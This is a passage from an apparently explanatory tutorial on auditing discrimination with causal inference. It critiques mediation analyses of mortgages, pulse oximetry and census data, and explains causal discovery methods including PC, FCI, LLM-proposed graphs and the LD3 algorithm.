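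The analysis allows for hidden causes of both the mediators and denial, such as inherited wealth. It uses interventional effects, which give Black applicants finances drawn at random from white applicants in similar tracts, instead of the finances each would have had if white. These effects don't require the cross-world condition, so they can help when there is a recanting witness, but they don't remove hidden confounding between the mediators and the outcome.

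The proof goes wrong in its first step. It assumes that within similar tracts, race is unrelated to Y(x, m), the decision an applicant would receive with race x and finances m. It then estimates the average of Y(x, m) from the applicants of race x who actually have finances m. But those applicants may differ in hidden ways from other applicants of race x. The step is valid only if Y(x, m) is also independent of finances M given race and the covariates, which is the condition Rajamanickam set out to avoid.

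The certificate example meets all of the paper's stated assumptions, yet the paper's formulas give a direct effect of −7 points and an indirect effect of +7 when both are zero. If the outcome were rejection instead of hiring, the formulas would give a direct effect of +7 points. Rajamanickam's further argument would imply that this is a conservative lower bound on discrimination, even though there is no discrimination in the example. The 1.9 points for mortgages are therefore not a lower bound either, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

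The credit scores are another problem, because the public mortgage data don't include them. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the stated reason for denial when it wasn't. The supposed mediator therefore depends on the lender's decision. If a lender charged Black borrowers higher rates because of their race, or falsely cited poor credit when denying them loans, the analysis would record them as having worse credit. These errors depend on the outcome, unlike ordinary measurement error, which is how Rajamanickam describes them. The analysis attributes 1.6 points of the gap to credit scores, and that figure deserves little weight.

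### People missing from the data

An auditor can hold a collider fixed unintentionally if the data include only people with one value of it. The numbers in the certificate example also work for police stops. Let X be race, U whether a person is carrying an illegal weapon, M whether police stop them and Y whether police arrest them. Police stop 20% of unarmed and 60% of armed white people, and 60% of unarmed and 80% of armed Black people. They then arrest the people they stopped who are armed. The records cover only stops, and in them 75% of white people and 57% of Black people are arrested.

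Police seem to treat Black people more leniently, even though they stop unarmed Black people three times as often. Discrimination in arrests could also go unnoticed. If police arrested 30% of the unarmed Black people they stopped but none of the unarmed white people, the arrest rates would be 70% for Black people and 75% for white people. No adjustment using the stop records alone can correct this, because everyone in them was stopped (M = 1). The auditor needs outside information about people police did not stop.

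Lending and hiring data have the same weakness if discrimination affects who applies. Rajamanickam also kept only applications that ended in a loan or a denial, which left out people who withdrew. If lenders discouraged some Black applicants until they withdrew, the analysis would miss it.

A group can also be in the data but have too few members comparable to those in the other group. The formulas require an average outcome for each group at each relevant combination of mediators and confounders. To estimate the natural direct effect of treating men as women, the data must include women with every combination that occurs among men. The WCDE has a stricter requirement, since it can give weight to combinations that occur in neither group. When such people are missing or rare, statistical software will usually still produce an estimate, either by extrapolating from people with other combinations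 or by giving a few people very large weights.

The auditor should therefore count the people in each group for each combination of values of the adjustment variables or, if there are many variables, check how well the variables predict group membership. Where they predict it almost perfectly, few people have a comparable person in the other group. The auditor can restrict the audit to the range where both groups appear, but the result then applies only to people in that range.

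### Double machine learning and the pulse-oximeter study

Even if the conditions hold, the auditor still has to estimate every average and probability in the formulas. With dozens of variables, most combinations of values occur once or never, so a model has to fill the gaps. Double machine learning combines models that predict outcomes with models that predict group membership, and uses the latter to calculate weights.

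Suppose an outcome model predicts that doctors will ventilate 40% of Black patients of a certain type, but the real figure is 44%. If a quarter of all patients of that type are Black, each Black patient gets a weight of four, so that together they represent the whole type. Adding the average weighted prediction error raises the estimate for the type to 44%. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the model used to set the weights, so two moderately accurate models can give an accurate estimate. If either model is exactly right, the bias disappears. To keep the models from fitting chance patterns in the patients they are applied to, the analyst splits the data into parts and makes predictions for each part using models trained on the others.

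Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, applied this method to a medical device. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin and tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen. The researchers examined how much this error affects doctors' use of invasive ventilation. The confounders are age, sex and earlier illness. One set of mediators (V) contains the oximeter readings, more accurate readings from arterial blood, and the difference between them. The other (W) contains measurements such as temperature, respiratory rate and laboratory results.

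The chosen path is race → V → ventilation, and the formula is the one given above for driving experience. It requires a correction at each of three stages: the outcome, the oxygen readings and the other measurements. Zhang and colleagues split the data into five parts and rescaled the weights to average one, which made the estimates more stable. They found these effects of being Black rather than white, with 95% confidence intervals:

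| Data | Patients ventilated (percentage points) | Length of ventilation (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, hospitals across the US | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oximetry path hardly affects whether doctors ventilate a patient but does affect how long the ventilation lasts. Leaving out the other measurements could exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign.

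The intervals look too narrow. The data include about 4,000 Black patients from eICU and 400 from MIMIC-IV. In a simulation based on eICU, with 32,000 patients, the same method had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but the interval for the real eICU data extends only 0.02 points on either side of the estimate. This may be because the intervals measure the uncertainty in the average of the study's 500 resamples instead of the spread among them. If so, they should be about 22 times as wide, and all four would include zero.

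The identification conditions may also not hold. The path is identifiable only if W and V have no hidden common cause and V does not affect W. But a low oxygen reading can lead to treatment that changes a patient's later respiratory rate and blood results, which would make V a recanting witness. The study averages each patient's measurements over time, so it can't separate earlier readings from later ones. It also includes only patients who had an arterial blood test soon after an oximeter reading. If a falsely reassuring reading leads a doctor to skip the blood test, the patients most affected by the device's error may be missing from the data.

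Double machine learning can't solve any of these problems. With unlimited data from the certificate example, it would still estimate a direct effect of −7 points.

### Bounds

The data may limit an effect to a range even when they can't determine its exact value. In the certificate example, we want to know how many men and women would be hired if everyone had a certificate. Of the 200 men, 60 have one and were hired, 20 have one and were rejected, and 120 have none. If those 120 had certificates, the employer might hire anywhere from none to all of them, so it would hire between 60 and 180 men, or 30% to 90%. The same reasoning gives 80 to 140 women, or 40% to 70%. The controlled direct effect is therefore between −50 and +40 points. This range is wide, and more applicants would not narrow it, but it includes the true value of zero and requires no assumption about hidden causes of the certificate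 and hiring.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* automates this kind of search for more complicated graphs. A hidden variable could take any number of values, but 17 are enough to reproduce any pattern in four linked yes-or-no variables and any possible value of the effect. The algorithm draws thousands of models that fit the data, computes the effect in each and reports the range that contains 95% of the computed effects. This range is less cautious than the one for certificates because it leaves out extreme models and depends on starting assumptions about how likely each model is.

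For COMPAS, the recidivism score used in Florida, the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score is between −23.5 and +0.1 points. The spurious effect of race is between 23.5 and 27.7 points. The direct effect of race is exactly zero, but only because the assumed graph has no causal path from race to the score. This also rules out an indirect effect, so the spurious effect must account for the whole gap of 25.4 points, which is why its range is so narrow.

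Even without hidden confounding, the data may only give bounds on how many people an effect harms. In the earlier hiring example, the employer hires 54% of men but would hire 36% of them if they were women. At least 18% of men would therefore lose the job, but the figure could be as high as 54% if the 36% were all men the employer now rejects. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds separately for direct and indirect effects, and narrows them by calculating them for people with similar characteristics before averaging.

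They applied the method to a US experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. On average, the offer improved adults' mental health. Yet between 32% and 46% of adults were worse off through routes other than neighbourhood poverty, and between 4% and 94% were worse off through neighbourhood poverty. The second range is so wide that it barely narrows down how common that harm was. Both ranges count any decline, however small, and rest on the assumption that the data include every relevant confounder.

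### Sensitivity analysis

A range that allows for any hidden cause is often too wide to help. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion, often using the E-value. For the 1.9-point direct effect on mortgage denial, Rajamanickam reports an E-value of 1.68. A hidden cause could reduce the estimate to zero only if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68, meaning that it made each at least 68% more common.

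But the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points. The E-value for its lower end is only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden cause could make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An auditor can also choose a plausible strength and report the resulting range. If a hidden cause has risk ratios of a and b with race and denial, it can change the ratio between the two groups' denial rates by a factor of at most:

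ab / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the auditor thinks neither association exceeds 1.5. The factor is then 2.25 / 2 = 1.125. The estimated direct effect multiplies the white denial rate of 9.5% by about 1.20. Dividing and multiplying 1.20 by 1.125 gives a direct effect between 0.6 and 3.3 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor could justify the choice of 1.5 by comparing it with the associations for measured variables, such as income.

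If a hidden cause affects both the mediators and denial, its association with race has to be measured among applicants with the same finances. Race and the hidden cause can be associated among these applicants even if they are unrelated in the population, as sex and skill were among certificate holders. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* derives bounds for this case. None of these ranges accounts for the credit scores being inferred, so the auditor would also need to repeat the analysis with lenders' own records of the scores.

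## Learning the whole causal graph from data

All these calculations require a causal graph, even if it only sorts the variables into confounders and mediators. If nobody can draw that graph with confidence, an auditor can try to infer it from the data. Global causal discovery algorithms search for every arrow among the recorded variables. They often recover only part of the graph, and different algorithms can return different graphs for the same data, so the choice of algorithm can change the audit's conclusion.

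### How the PC algorithm works

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, removes links between variables it finds to be independent, then works out the direction of the remaining links. Suppose, in the loan example, that religion affects where people live, the lender considers district and income, and approved applicants are more likely to open an account. The true arrows are then religion → district, district → approval, income → approval and approval → account.

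PC starts without this knowledge. It links each of the five variables to every other, which makes ten links, and then takes these steps:

1. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. Income is unrelated to religion and to district, so PC removes two links.
2. Test the remaining pairs with one other variable held fixed. Religion and approval are unrelated among people in the same district. Religion, district and income are each unrelated to opening an account once approval is fixed. PC removes four more links.
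3. Repeat with two or more variables held fixed. Here this removes nothing, and the four true links remain.
4. Find the colliders. District and income both have a link to approval but not to each other, and they were unrelated before PC held approval fixed. Approval must therefore be a collider, so PC draws district → approval ← income.
5. Work out what follows. If the last link ran account → approval, approval would be a collider between district and account, and those two would be unrelated without holding approval fixed. They were not, so PC draws approval → account.

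The link between religion and district stays undirected because the data fit either direction equally well. PC therefore returns an equivalence class of two graphs, one with the chain and one with the fork from the earlier loan example. Because both graphs have the same links, PC determines whether religion and approval are directly linked, but not whether district is a mediator or a confounder.

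PC assumes that the graph has no cycles and that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects cancel out. Discrimination can violate faithfulness. If an employer penalises women directly and an indirect effect of the same size favours them, sex and hiring are unrelated overall. PC then removes the link between them in its first step, even though the employer discriminates.

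### GES, LiNGAM and FCI

Other algorithms use different evidence or weaker assumptions:

| Algorithm | Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Removes links by independence tests, then directs the rest | No cycles, hidden common causes or exact cancellation | An equivalence class |
| GES (greedy equivalence search) | Adds and removes links to improve a score | As for PC, and a score that suits the data | An equivalence class |
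| LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) | Uses the distribution of the noise to find directions | Linear effects, non-Gaussian noise, continuous variables, no cycles or hidden common causes | One graph |
| FCI (fast causal inference) | Works like PC, with extra tests and more cautious arrows | No cycles or exact cancellation | A class of graphs that may include hidden common causes |

GES starts with no links. It keeps adding the link that most improves the score until no addition helps, and then removes links in the same way. The usual score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter. With enough loan data, GES would also leave the link between religion and district undirected, because both directions get the same score.

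LiNGAM can choose between such directions. Suppose two coin tosses each give +1 or −1, A is the first result, and B is the sum of the two. The best linear prediction of B from A is A, and the error is +1 or −1 whatever A is. The best linear prediction of A from B is B/2, and the error is zero when B is 2 or −2 but +1 or −1 when B is 0. The error depends on the predictor only in the second case, so the arrow must run from A to B. If the noise were Gaussian (normally distributed), the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and LiNGAM could not choose between them.

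FCI does not assume that the data include every common cause. In the loan example, it would rule out an effect of approval on district but leave open whether district affects approval or a hidden variable affects both. This result is less specific than PC's, but it better reflects the uncertainty when the data may lack an important variable.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) tested all four algorithms on 100,000 cases simulated from a graph with six variables and seven links. PC, FCI and GES each directed four links correctly and left three undirected, which more data would not have resolved. LiNGAM directed every link but got the graph wrong because the simulation used Gaussian noise. With uniform noise, it recovered the whole graph. An auditor who gets a complete graph from LiNGAM therefore has to check that the data meet its assumptions.

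### How one error leads to others

PC builds the graph from the results of independence tests, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose each link in the loan graph corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 and the effects are linear. The correlation between religion and approval is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With 1,000 applicants, a test at the 1% significance level would almost always detect a correlation of 0.2, but would detect one of 0.04 only about one time in ten.

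PC would therefore usually remove the link between religion and approval in step 1 instead of step 2. Removing it is correct, but PC records that the two are unrelated with nothing held fixed, and in step 4 it treats this as the sign of a collider. It then draws religion → district ← approval, which wrongly implies that loan decisions determined where applicants already lived.

Auditors can forbid such arrows by sorting the variables into tiers by time and allowing no arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. The tiers don't correct errors in the tests. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, and each pair can be tested in 988 ways by holding up to three of the other 18 variables fixed. PC skips most of these tests by testing only variables that are still linked, but wrongly removing a link changes which tests it runs next. Chikahara (2026) points out in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* that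 the errors can accumulate until they undermine any guarantee of fairness based on the graph.

Small samples also bias PC towards finding no direct discrimination. PC removes a link whenever a test fails to detect an association, even if the sample is too small to reveal one. A stricter significance level makes this bias worse, while a looser one leaves more false links. An auditor should therefore repeat the search at several levels and check whether the link between the protected attribute and the decision remains.

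### Different graphs for the same defendants

Binkytė and colleagues also applied four algorithms to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida: PC, FCI, GES and SBCN, which was designed for discrimination data. The variables were race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed another violent crime within two years. PC and FCI found a direct link between race and reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. An auditor who equated a direct link with discrimination would reach opposite conclusions depending on the algorithm.

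The results also varied within one equivalence class. PC left the links from race to age and to sex undirected. Binkytė and colleagues treated prior offences as an acceptable mediator, and age and sex as unacceptable ones. They then calculated the effect of race through the unacceptable mediators for each graph in PC's class. Positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants:

| Direction of the two links | Effect through age and sex (percentage points) |
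|---|---|
| Race → age, race → sex | 9.6 |
| Race → age, sex → race | −1.8 |
| Age → race, race → sex | −6.4 |

These figures come from the same data and algorithm, yet reversing one arrow changes the result from a disadvantage to an advantage. The total effect of race ranged from 5.0 points, when both age and sex were confounders in FCI's graph, to 12.5 points, the entire gap, when neither was a confounder.

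Subject knowledge would have narrowed these ranges, because neither race nor age affects the other. Black and white defendants probably differ in age because of whom police arrest and courts convict, or because of some other cause missing from the data. PC cannot represent either explanation, so any direction it gives the edge between race and age is wrong. The outcome is also recorded reoffending rather than a decision about the defendant, so even a correct direct effect would not show that a judge or a risk score had discriminated.

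### A heart-failure audit with an expert's graph

In most real datasets nobody knows the true graph, so researchers sometimes compare the algorithms with an expert's drawing. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, did this with records of 299 heart-failure patients. The protected attribute was gender and the outcome was death. A specialist helped to draw 27 links among 13 variables, and the researchers counted how many each algorithm found, ignoring direction:

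| Algorithm | Expert's links found | Share of the 27 | Links not in the expert's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 0.26 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 0.26 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 0.22 | 1 |
| LiNGAM | 10 | 0.37 | 3 |

All four methods missed most of the expert's links. This is roughly what one would expect with so few patients, because the tests can detect only strong associations. LiNGAM found the most, even though it assumes continuous variables and gender, smoking and death take only two values.

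Nagesh and colleagues then estimated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under FCI's. The direct effect was −6.9% under the expert's graph and +3.2% under FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively. But both estimates under the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39%, far larger than these differences. The direct effect was indistinguishable from zero under either graph, so its change of sign is not evidence that the choice of graph reversed a real effect.

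The roles of the variables changed more clearly. In FCI's graph, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was the only remaining mediator, and its contribution fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. Every other mediator in the expert's graph became a confounder, so its contribution counted as spurious. But a condition such as anaemia cannot affect a patient's gender. FCI also left some variables with no links at all. These are neither mediators nor confounders, so an auditor who has to put them in one group or the other will get a misleading breakdown.

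The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard for judging the algorithms. It came from one specialist and the medical literature, after the data had been collected. It also contained cycles, which the algorithms assume do not exist. A link that an algorithm "missed" may therefore be the specialist's mistake.

### Sex and income in the Adult census data

The Adult dataset, which records whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year, is a standard benchmark in fairness research. Women are about 19 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income. Published analyses attribute this gap to very different paths:

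| Analysis | Source of the graph | Role of marital status | Direct effect | Main other effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PC, 11 variables | Mediator | 2.5 | 17.5 through marital status |
| Binkytė and colleagues | PC, 7 variables | Mediator | 0 | −0.3 to 18.4 through age or marital status |
| Berarducci and colleagues, example 1 | Chosen by the user, 4 variables | Left out | About 16 | About 3, indirect and spurious |
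| Berarducci and colleagues, example 2 | Chosen by the user, 6 variables | "Relationship" is a confounder | −0.5 | 16.8 spurious |

Positive numbers are percentage-point disadvantages for women. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who applied their 5-point threshold and concluded that the data contained substantial indirect discrimination but no direct discrimination. The last two rows come from *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a tool called FairMind. The user assigns each variable a role in the standard fairness model, and FairMind calculates the effects without learning a graph.

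Whether marital status is included explains most of the difference between 2.5 and 16 points. In Berarducci and colleagues' first example, education is a confounder, weekly working hours are the only mediator, and marital status is missing, so any influence of sex that passes through marriage or occupation counts as direct. Zhang and colleagues included marital status and found that nearly the whole gap passed through it. The 16-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how differently employers pay men and women in the same position.

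The second example includes "relationship", which records whether a person is a husband, a wife, unmarried and so on. This variable is closely related to marital status, but here it is a confounder. The spurious effect is now close in size to the 17.5 points of indirect discrimination that Zhang and colleagues found, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination. Zhang and colleagues could not have reached that conclusion, because they assumed that nothing in the data causes sex, which rules out a spurious effect.

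This example also lacks comparable men and women, because hardly any women are recorded as husbands or men as wives. The data therefore can't show how much such people would earn. To avoid empty combinations of values, FairMind in effect adds one imaginary person with a high income and one with a low income to every combination, so the estimated chance of a high income is 50% where there are no real people. The near-zero direct effect is therefore based partly on imaginary people. They may also explain why the raw gap is 17.4 points in this example and 19 in the other, since a raw gap should not depend on which other variables the user selects.

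Preprocessing also affects the learned graph. Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values because PC would otherwise have taken too long. Holding such a coarse variable fixed still leaves differences within each group, for instance between people who work slightly over 40 hours a week and people who work 80. Their data also had 65,123 rows, although the dataset contains 48,842 people. The 16,281 extra rows match the number of people Binkytė and colleagues left out when they used 32,561, so Zhang and colleagues may have counted those people twice. Duplicates make associations look more certain than they are, which may have helped PC to keep a weak direct link between sex and income. Binkytė and colleagues used the same algorithm, software and significance level and found no such link.

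Zhang and colleagues analysed Dutch census data in the same way and found the reverse pattern. Sex had a direct effect of 22.0 points on occupation and an effect of 0.1 points through marital status. The procedure therefore doesn't always attribute most of the effect to marital status. But income and occupation in a census reflect decisions by thousands of employers and by the workers themselves, so none of these figures shows how any particular employer behaved.

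### Asking language models for the arrows

Large language models can also supply arrows, because their training text contains a great deal about how named variables relate. The simplest method is to ask about every pair, which takes 190 questions for 20 variables. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, reduced the number by asking about the most informative pairs first. They score each pair by how strongly the variables are associated in the data, the model's confidence in earlier answers, and how often they have already asked. They ask GPT-4 whether one variable causes the other, and add an arrow if the answer is yes and the arrow does not complete a cycle.

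Zanna and Sano (2026), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, tested methods on an artificial version of the Adult data with a known graph of 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from race and sex to income. Their method found 46% of the true arrows, and 79% of the arrows it drew were correct. GES found 58% of the true arrows, but only 37% of the arrows it drew were correct. PC found 42%, and 35% of its arrows were correct. Zanna and Sano's method found both direct arrows and did not draw a false arrow from age to income. PC and GES missed the direct effects, while simpler language-model methods included the false arrow.

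This test favoured the method. Zanna and Sano report the best configuration from a search over settings, and in the 2025 version they chose settings for a medical graph by comparing the results with the true graph, which an auditor would not have. They also based the artificial graph partly on earlier fairness papers, which may have been in GPT-4's training data. On a medical graph with 221 variables and 770 arrows, the method found only about 8% of the arrows.

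In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for whole graphs instead of single arrows. The model proposes three complete graphs from the names and descriptions of the variables, and code ranks them. The model then merges the best two and edits the result, and code removes any cycles. This takes three requests regardless of the number of variables. On a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 19 arrows, the method averaged 9.4 missing, extra or reversed arrows over five runs. Asking about one variable at a time averaged 13.0, and asking about each pair averaged 17.8.

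The better graphs did not give better fairness verdicts. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, and the effect is clearly negative. The three language-model methods reached the wrong verdict in 12 of 15 runs. The whole-graph method was wrong in all five runs, each time finding no effect. In four of them, sex had no arrows. The editing step was partly responsible, because it has the model delete weakly justified arrows, and in three runs this removed every remaining arrow from sex. Asking the model about pairs of variables instead produced a false direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five runs.

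Here a single arrow out of 19 determines whether the verdict is right, so a graph's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is good enough for an audit. The algorithms that used data did little better. PC found no path from sex to the score. GES reached the right verdict by accident. It found nine paths whose effects largely cancelled out, and it gave the true path the wrong sign.

This was a small study, with one path in simulated data, 100 cases and GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024. Stronger models may well identify the effect of sex on brain volume. A more basic problem is that the answers depend on the names of the variables. A model asked whether race affects loan approval can report what usually happens, but its answer would be the same for a lender that discriminates and one that doesn't. In Zanna and Sano's method, the data influence which questions the model gets, but the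 model's answer determines whether the graph includes the arrow. Language models are therefore more useful for suggesting how background variables relate, such as whether education affects occupation, than for determining whether the arrow being audited exists.

### Working with a partly known graph

An auditor can also look for conclusions that hold even when part of the graph is unknown. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort the other variables by whether the protected attribute affects them in every graph of the class, in none or only in some. A prediction that uses only variables from the "none" group is counterfactually fair whichever graph is true.

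This caution can make predictions less accurate. In simulations with ten variables, the typical error was 0.62 for a model that used every variable and 1.14 for one that used only variables the attribute definitely doesn't affect. Adding the variables it might affect reduced the error to 1.03 but reintroduced a little unfairness. Predictions then changed by 0.02 on average when the attribute changed, compared with 0.29 for the full model. Zuo and colleagues derived the equivalence classes from the true graphs, so these figures don't include errors from learning a class from data.

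If nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, every undirected link at the attribute becomes an arrow out of it. Zuo and colleagues prove that every other variable then belongs to either the "every graph" or the "none" group, so none are uncertain. In the loan example, this assumption gives religion → district, so district is a mediator. In records of 395 students, GES and this assumption implied that sex affected drinking, going out and study time. Leaving out sex and these variables raised the error in predicted grades only from 3.49 to 3.51.

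The assumption can mislead even for sex or race, where it seems harmless, if a link comes from a hidden cause or from how people were selected into the data. For the Florida defendants, it would direct the links between race and the other two traits as race → age and race → sex. The resulting graph has the largest unfair indirect effect, 9.6 points, and attributes the entire 12.5-point gap to race. Zuo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming no hidden confounders and no selection into the data.

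Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping the variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical test scores, and learning only the arrows between clusters. Several cluster graphs may still fit the data, and they can require different adjustment sets. The method finds candidate adjustment sets that cover the possible graphs, measures a prediction model's unfairness under each, and trains the model to reduce the greatest unfairness. A model is unfair in this sense if its average prediction would change when an intervention changed the protected attribute and held fixed any features the user considers acceptable.

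In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters, this method had an average unfairness of 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two methods that learned a graph of the individual variables. Its predictions were at least as accurate, but results varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036. On the Adult data, the methods had almost the same unfairness, 0.014 and 0.015, and the calculation assumed that a graph from earlier research was correct. The method still assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the features, and the user must choose clusters that do not form a cycle.

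Chikahara's method trains prediction models, but an auditor can handle uncertainty the same way, by calculating an effect under every graph that fits the data and reporting the range. In the loan example, the indirect effect of religion is either 0 or 24 points before the auditor considers timing. Clusters also make an audit harder because they don't show the arrows inside them. If address and driving experience are in the same cluster, the auditor can't separate an unfair path through one from a fair path through the other.

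Some audits don't need most of the graph. To check whether a lender responds to religion, an auditor needs to know the direct causes of approval, not how all the other variables affect each other. Binkytė and colleagues suggested that a discovery algorithm for fairness could search the graph only near the protected attribute. LD3 applies a similar idea to the part around the decision.

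## Using LD3 to find the direct causes of a decision

To find out whether a lender responds to religion, an auditor can identify everything else that directly affects approval, compare applicants who match on all of it, and check whether religion still predicts the decision. If it does, religion is a direct cause too. Maasch and colleagues designed LD3 to find the other direct causes and run this check. *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) argues that local searches of this kind take less computation than learning the whole graph and can be more robust.

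### Eight groups of variables

The auditor gives LD3 the protected attribute X, the outcome Y, a list of other recorded variables, a conditional independence test and a significance level. LD3 sorts the variables by the paths that connect them to X and Y. The groups come from an earlier algorithm, LDP, which Maasch et al. (2023) introduced in *Local Discovery by Partitioning*. Every variable belongs to exactly one group:

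| Group | Connection to X and Y | Example for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confounders | Affect both X and Y | Region, if it shapes religion and the lender considers it |
| 2. Colliders | Paths from X and Y meet at them | Consulting a religious adviser, if this depends on religion and loan size |
| 3. Mediators | Pass on the effect of X to Y | Education and income |
| 4. Separate causes | Affect Y but are unrelated to X | Loan size |
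| 5. Instruments | Affect X, and reach Y only through X | Grandparents' religion |
| 6. Effects of Y | Connected to X only through Y | Opening an account after approval |
| 7. Effects of X | Connected to Y only through X | Form of address |
| 8. Irrelevant variables | Unconnected to either | Day of application |

Only confounders, mediators and separate causes can be parents of Y, but some of them affect Y only through another variable, as education does if the lender looks only at income. The confounder and mediator groups also include stand-ins, such as a dialect that reflects the applicant's region but does not affect approval. LD3 has to remove both the indirect causes and the stand-ins.

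### A loan example

Suppose an auditor has records for two religious groups of equal size. The data follow these rules, which the auditor does not know:

| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| Region | Half of the applicants grew up and live in the north, half in the south |
| Religion | Group 1 makes up 20% of applicants in the north and 80% in the south |
| Education | 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a degree |
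| Income | 75% of graduates and 25% of other applicants have a high income |
| Loan size | Half of the applicants want a small loan |
| Form of address | 10% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 use a religious title |
| Day of application | Unrelated to everything else |
| Approval | A 20% chance, plus 20 points for living in the north, 30 for a high income and 20 for a small loan |

This lender ignores religion but approves 64% of group 0 and 46% of group 1. A second, biased lender follows the same rule except that it deducts 10 points from everyone in group 1, so it approves only 36% of them. LD3 should return a structural direct criterion (SDC) of 0 for the impartial lender and 1 for the biased one.

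### The algorithm line by line

In this summary, Z is the variable LD3 is testing, "Z ⊥ Y" means that Z and Y are independent, and "Z ⊥ Y | X" means that they are independent once X is fixed:

| Lines | Condition | What LD3 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z ⊥ X and Z ⊥ Y | Drops Z as irrelevant |
| 4 | Z and Y are associated, but Z ⊥ Y \| X | Drops Z as an instrument or an effect of X |
| 5 | Z ⊥ X, but Z and X are associated once Y is fixed | Sets Z aside as a separate cause |
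| 7–8 | Z and Y are associated once X, the separate causes and all other remaining variables are fixed | Keeps Z as a parent of Y |
| 9–10 | A separate cause and Y are associated once X, the parents from line 8 and the other separate causes are fixed | Keeps the separate cause as a parent of Y |
| 11 | | Returns all the parents it has kept |
| 12–13 | X ⊥ Y once the parents from line 8 are fixed | Sets the SDC to 0, or to 1 if the condition fails |

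Lines 1, 2 and 6 only keep track of which variables remain. The figures below are for the impartial lender, but every test except the last gives the same result for the biased lender.

Line 3 drops the day of application because it is unrelated to both religion and approval. A parent of Y would be associated with Y unless its influence happened to cancel out.

Line 4 drops the form of address. Applicants who use a religious title have an approval rate about 10 points lower than the others, but among people of the same religion the rates are equal, so the title is connected to approval only through religion. It is therefore not a parent of Y, because a parent has its own arrow into Y, which fixing X cannot block.

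In this example, LD3 would not drop grandparents' religion at line 4. Region and grandparents' religion both affect the applicant's religion, which makes the applicant's religion a collider, so fixing it creates an association between them. Among members of group 1, those whose grandparents belonged to group 0 are more likely to come from the south. Since region affects approval, grandparents' religion would still predict approval. LD3 would drop grandparents' religion at line 8, which also fixes region.

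Line 5 finds loan size, which is unrelated to religion among all applicants but related to it among approved applicants. Small loans make up 58% of the approved loans in group 0 and 61% in group 1. Members of group 1 have fewer other advantages, so those who are approved are slightly more likely to have asked for a small loan. This pattern arises because approval is a collider between religion and loan size, and it distinguishes separate causes from the other groups of variables.

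Region, education and income remain, because each is associated with religion and still predicts approval among people of the same religion. LD3 now tests each of them with everything else fixed, and then tests loan size:

| Variable | Fixed variables | Remaining difference in approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Religion, loan size, education, income | 20 points | Kept |
| Education | Religion, loan size, region, income | 0 | Dropped |
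| Income | Religion, loan size, region, education | 30 points | Kept |
| Loan size | Religion, region, income | 20 points | Kept |

Graduates have an approval rate 15 points higher than other applicants of the same religion, but only because they earn more, so education makes no difference once income is fixed. The visit to a religious adviser is similarly connected to approval only through religion and loan size, so line 8 would drop it. If the data included the house price, and it affected only loan size, LD3 would set it aside at line 5 and drop it at line 10.

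LD3 returns region, income and loan size. For the last test, it fixes region and income and compares the two religious groups:

| Region and income | Group 0, either lender | Group 1, impartial lender | Group 1, biased lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, high | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| North, low | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| South, high | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| South, low | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The impartial lender's 18-point gap disappears, so LD3 sets the SDC to 0. The biased lender's 10-point penalty remains in every row, so LD3 sets the SDC to 1.

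The auditor should also read the list of parents. If a lender penalised religious titles instead of religion itself, LD3 would return form of address as a parent and could set the SDC to 0. That result would not clear the lender, as with names on the delivery company's forms.

### The number of tests

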